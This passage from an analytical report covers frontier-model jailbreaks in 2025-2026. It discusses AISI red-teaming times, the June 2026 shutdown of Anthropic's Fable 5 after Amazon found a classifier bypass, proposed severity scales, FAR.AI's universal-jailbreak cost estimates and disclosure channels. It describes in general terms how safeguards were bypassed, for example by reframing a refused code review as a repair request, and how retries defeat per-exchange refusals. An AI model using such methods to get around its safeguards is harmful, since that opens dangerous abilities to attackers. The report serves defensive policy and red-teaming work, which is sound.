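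AISI's specialists took months to develop the attack, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. AISI's accounts were exempt from bans, and on an ordinary account the repeated flags would probably have ended the attempt. AISI withheld some details and told both companies before publishing, and both have since built specific countermeasures.

AISI doubts that better classifiers alone can solve the problem. It advises companies to look for suspicious patterns across many requests as well as judging each request separately.

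The arithmetic of false alarms supports this advice. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, a harmless user gets an average of half a flag over 1,000 exchanges. If flags fell at random, only about one such user in 6,000 would collect five or more, whereas an attacker whose early attempts mostly fail could collect five in an afternoon. Five flags are therefore much stronger evidence of misuse than one, but they still don't justify an automatic ban, because some harmless users, like the chemistry teacher, aren't flagged at random.

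### Ten minutes or seven hours

AISI also records how long its experts need to break each system. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading models released six months apart, both tested on requests for help with biological weapons. Breaking the first took ten minutes, because a publicly known attack worked. Breaking the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak. AISI still found one, as it had for every system it had tested. The answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

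The improvement is uneven. In the talk on his team's testing, Davies said one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, some took around 30 minutes and others around five hours. He credits the gains to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers, and sees only a weak link between robustness and capability. In AISI's data from a public attack competition, scores on a science test accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. Panfilov and colleagues had found a stronger link in open models.

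Results from 2026 show no clear trend. Davies's team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, though that isn't directly comparable with the seven hours for biology. In July, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, while the cheapest of the four models it tested cost less than a hundredth as much to break. Yet AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing up to its launch, according to the security firm Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card. Some took only hours, but the testers had much more access than an ordinary user.

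Robustness can also decline from one model to the next. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the company adjusted what the models refuse after seeing jailbreak resistance get worse.

Every system AISI tested has been broken, but the best have become much harder to break. Which of these facts matters more depends on the attacker. A state-backed team would hardly notice seven hours of work or a bill for $14,000. The classifiers were designed to stop novices, and AISI expects someone without its experts' skill to need far longer.

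The case for progress is weaker because jailbreaks can be copied. Others could reuse a jailbreak that took one expert seven hours to find, and the ten-minute result shows how quickly an attack can succeed when a working one is already public. The time needed to find a jailbreak therefore protects against novices only if the company finds and blocks it quickly.

The 40-fold figure also comes from only two systems, in the field that companies defend best, so the gain may not be as large for fraud or malware. For biological misuse, though, the change from looking up a known attack to inventing a new one is large enough to be real, and it happened while attackers were improving.

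AISI argues that strong safeguards are worthwhile even if they can be broken, because they can delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes easily and widely available, which gives society time to prepare. The delay is limited because open models eventually acquire the same abilities without the classifiers. In late 2025, AISI cited estimates that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones.

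## June to November 2026: judging how serious a jailbreak is

If testers can break every system they try, a new jailbreak is no surprise, and its importance depends on how much harm it could do. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic had about a day to judge how much harm one jailbreak could do. They disagreed, and two of the world's most capable models went offline for more than two weeks.

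### The shutdown of Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. It released the same model to the public, with stronger safeguards, as Fable 5. Fable's classifiers had a wider safety margin than those of any earlier release, so they blocked harmless cybersecurity requests more often.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past those classifiers and told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on June 11 during a call with the White House about another subject, and officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary. He did, and added that the hacking abilities of all the leading models worried him, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies also called officials that evening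 or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

On June 12 the government told Anthropic to take both models down within 90 minutes, but Anthropic left them up. At 5:21 p.m. it received a directive that barred foreign nationals anywhere in the world from using them, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. This was the first time the US government had used export controls to restrict an AI model, according to the think tank CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026).

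The results from Amazon's researchers sound modest. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, or flaws an attacker might use, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Security teams use such demonstrations, called proofs of concept, to understand and repair flaws. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the report unpaid at Anthropic's request. In an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes, she says Fable refused to review some deliberately insecure code for security problems but complied when the researchers asked it to repair the code. They then carried out some further steps by hand. She called this "the model working as intended".

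### Two accounts of the same jailbreak

Officials complained about both the jailbreak and Anthropic's response to it. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials describe a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Mythos. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Officials expected a quick response because the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI.

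People close to Anthropic deny that it refused to fix anything. They say the government set a deadline in its first call but gave no details of the threat. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company to pull the model. Nothing published shows which account is right.

There is better evidence about the jailbreak itself, and most of it favors Anthropic. In Anthropic's tests of other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same proof of concept, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but Moussouris and the security researcher Alex Stamos read the evidence the same way. Stamos, who had spoken with technical staff involved, said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models,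 according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

These tests measure what the jailbreak produced, but officials also worried about what it might produce next. Only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos, and a method that gets a minor result from one piece of code might get a serious one from another. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. By that reasoning, almost any hole in Fable's safeguards is serious, even if the first results are minor.

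Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was minor and had only reached the safety margin. That description fits the vulnerabilities better than it fits the proof of concept, because Anthropic later listed exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable's classifiers are meant to block. Anthropic's statement on the night of the shutdown had mentioned only the vulnerabilities.

Anthropic's stronger argument was that every safeguard in the industry is open to some narrow jailbreak, so a government that recalls one model on those grounds would have to recall every model. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. The letter's legal basis was also doubtful. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible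 AI systems.

### The fix and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. On June 26 the government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce. In exchange for it, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and to tell them promptly about any significant jailbreak.

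The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic published no figure for the increase, but it is unsurprising because programmers often ask for help fixing faulty code. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a similar case, in which one of Fable's classifiers passed the writer's question to Opus 4.8 while he was using Fable to look for research papers on jailbreaks.

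Blocked coding requests also go to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 found the same vulnerabilities and wrote the same proof of concept. If those tests are right, the fix did very little to limit attackers and made things worse for ordinary programmers. It makes more sense as a precaution, in case the same wording could have led Fable to produce something more harmful.

### A scale for severity

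Anthropic then proposed a way to grade such findings, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale covers cybersecurity only and has four criteria:

- capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, including weaker models
- breadth: how many different tasks or targets the same technique works on
- ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
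- discoverability: how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level, for example when a narrow jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding counts as level 0.

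On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding is a level 0. Without that rule it would have scored points, because an ordinary rewording was enough and newspapers soon described it. If, as the officials say, the workaround opened up the full abilities of Mythos, the capability gain would be high and the level probably near the top. The scale doesn't settle the dispute, but it narrows it to whether the jailbroken Fable could do anything that other available models could not, which people can test.

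Anthropic illustrates the idea with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model find it in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that produced the same output would score zero.

This means that as freely available models become more dangerous, a given jailbreak of a guarded model scores lower, although it can do as much damage as before. The lower score is reasonable for deciding whether to recall one model, since a recall wouldn't take the ability away from anyone, but it would be a poor guide to the overall danger of jailbreaks.

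The scale also can't correct for differences in what each company prohibits. OpenAI allows ordinary users of GPT-5.6 to debug code and to look for vulnerabilities in it under human direction, so the request that counted as a jailbreak of Fable might have been allowed with GPT-5.6. A company with cautious filters will therefore receive more jailbreak reports than a permissive one, and a simple count would make it look less safe.

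CNAS had published a rival scale four days before Anthropic's. Three of its criteria roughly match Anthropic's, covering how widely a jailbreak works, how dangerous the unlocked material is and how many people could use the method. The fourth, depth, is how long the jailbreak lasts, whether for one reply, a conversation or a long task by an agent. Anthropic's scale doesn't score depth separately, though it matters a good deal in cybersecurity, where an attack can take hundreds of steps.

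Resilient Cyber compares the proposal with CVSS, the scoring system that the software industry has used for almost two decades. CVSS gave everyone a common language, but its ratings don't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed. A US government directive has since dropped it as the basis for repair deadlines. Jailbreak scores could go wrong in the same way, since a jailbroken customer-service bot is a very different problem from a jailbroken agent with access to a company's servers. Resilient Cyber would also prefer an independent body to own the scale, and favors OWASP, a security organization with its own draft scoring system, of which the author is a founding member.

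Anthropic called its detailed version an early draft and asked for comments, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The Frontier Model Forum's scale is also a draft.

### What a universal jailbreak costs

A severity scale grades individual jailbreaks, but in July FAR.AI compared whole models by estimating what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and forums. Software randomly combined these into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

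The team tried these attacks on 72 requests in each of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. Under FAR.AI's 75% threshold, an attack was universal if it worked on at least 55 of the 72 requests in any one area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
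|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok, about 6% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses more effectively, since both kinds of attack did well in the same areas.

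The counts are probably too low, because the judge models missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks that human reviewers recognized and rarely labeled a failure a success. An attack that worked on every request might therefore score only about 76%, barely over the threshold. In biology, where the judges missed 33%, such an attack could fall below it. The judges may miss fewer of the clearest successes, which would make the undercount smaller.

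The $14,000 is a statistical lower limit on the cost of finding a jailbreak, and nobody found one at that price. The random search alone could have missed many jailbreaks. If 0.3% of all possible combinations were universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random picks would still miss all of them about 5% of the time. The toolkit allows more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% would be over 300,000 jailbreaks. The expert's 500 failures make such a large number much less likely.

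FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the results. To meet it, a leading model must withstand known, easily found attacks, using defenses that other companies already run. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* states that passing certifies nothing. Failing is more informative, because it means the developer has left out protection that its competitors have shown to be practical. Newer models don't always do better. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in every other area Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3.

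### How GPT-5.6 could pass one test and fail another

FAR.AI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol seems to conflict with AISI's finding of universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the model's launch. According to Penligent, those jailbreaks kept working throughout long agent tasks and seemed to leave the model's hacking skills intact.

Both results can be true because the tests were different. FAR.AI sent each attack as a fixed, single message, sometimes with scripted follow-ups. It left out methods that adjust to the target's replies because it considered them too expensive to run across so many attacks, though it noted that they work especially well on the best-defended models. AISI's specialists had extra access and could keep adapting, as the *RedDarwin* agents did when they jailbroke the same model in October.

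The tests also covered different versions of the system. AISI tested before launch, and OpenAI says it reproduced and blocked the attacks AISI reported. FAR.AI tested the model the week after OpenAI published the system card. OpenAI's fixes can't be the whole explanation, though, because AISI expected more testing to find similar methods.

The results for GPT-5.5 show the same split. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it, but AISI developed one in six hours that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, The Decoder reported. Six hours of a specialist's time costs much less than $14,000, although that excludes the months AISI spent developing its methods. FAR.AI's comparison is therefore good evidence that Grok and Gemini were poorly protected, but weak evidence of how well protected the other two were.

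Anthropic said in June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that AISI had a jailbreak working in single exchanges within hours and in long agent tasks within days. Both statements can be true only if AISI's jailbreak was too narrow to count as universal, and Anthropic has not published a threshold for the term.

OpenAI treats the distinction between universal and narrow jailbreaks as central. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 hours of chip time spent on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, or about 80 years on a single chip. OpenAI worries less about narrow ones because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange needs its own jailbreak, OpenAI argues, the effort required of the attacker grows exponentially.

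That is true only if a failure ends the attack. Suppose a narrow jailbreak works 90% of the time and the attack takes 50 exchanges. The chance of getting through all 50 without a refusal is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But an attacker who can retry after each refusal needs only about 56 attempts on average. The argument therefore depends on bans that are quick and hard to get around.

### Who outsiders can tell

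Unlike Amazon, most people who find a jailbreak cannot reach Anthropic's staff or the Treasury secretary. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that such people often have no safe way to report it. Gleave runs FAR.AI. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the developer of Grok about a universal jailbreak and received only an automated reply, although he had included screenshots showing partly redacted instructions for a chemical weapon.

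OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept the company's verdict on how serious their finding is. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. It isn't clear whether such terms allow someone whose jailbreak works on several companies' models to warn the other companies. Google, Meta and Grok's developer leave jailbreaks out of their programs for reporting security flaws. Google says fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines, and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products.

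After the shutdown, Anthropic opened a less restrictive channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It pays nothing, but anyone can use it without signing an agreement. Reporters can also tell other affected companies, and can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic still keeps its program for biological and chemical weapons closed, and they suspect that political pressure explains the difference better than risk does.

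The case for secrecy is stronger than Barton-Cooper and Gleave allow. They model their proposal on the software industry, where researchers typically keep a flaw quiet for a few months while the company repairs it, and then publish. A software repair usually removes the flaw for good, but a patched jailbreak may work again after some rewording, as DAN did in 2023, so publishing the details can help attackers long after the fix. Their proposal partly addresses this, since it would let companies keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential and let researchers describe their work only in general terms.

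Their larger proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them by a public standard, alert every affected company and publish statistics on how long repairs take. A center at Carnegie Mellon University has done much the same for software since 1988. In July 2026 a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to that center, but it depends on the companies' cooperation.

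CNAS wants the US government to run a similar process, in which officials would reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models before choosing a response. In June, this would have let the government check for itself whether weaker models produced the same results before deciding whether to shut Fable down.

### The November pause

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, set out principles for AI laws and described steps Anthropic had taken on its own. The company has paused general release of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse. The pause is separate from its decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, which concerns alignment and the security of the weights.

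The pause does not affect existing models, so it avoids the worst feature of the June episode, which was withdrawing a model that people already relied on. Fable 5.2, released on November 9, three weeks before the announcement, stayed on sale.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is skeptical of the whole package because outsiders never saw the original training schedule and can't audit the delay, and because Anthropic alone decides when its work is good enough. The release pause has a similar weakness if only Anthropic judges its filters. A company could also make filters catch more misuse just by blocking more harmless requests, as happened with Fable's coding classifier, so a meaningful test would have to measure both.

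Amodei's proposals include outside testing, audits, and evaluators who work inside a company with employee-like access. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, who could in principle check whether the filters have improved, but they can't do much about other companies' models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). An attacker who can't get Anthropic's newest model can try those instead.
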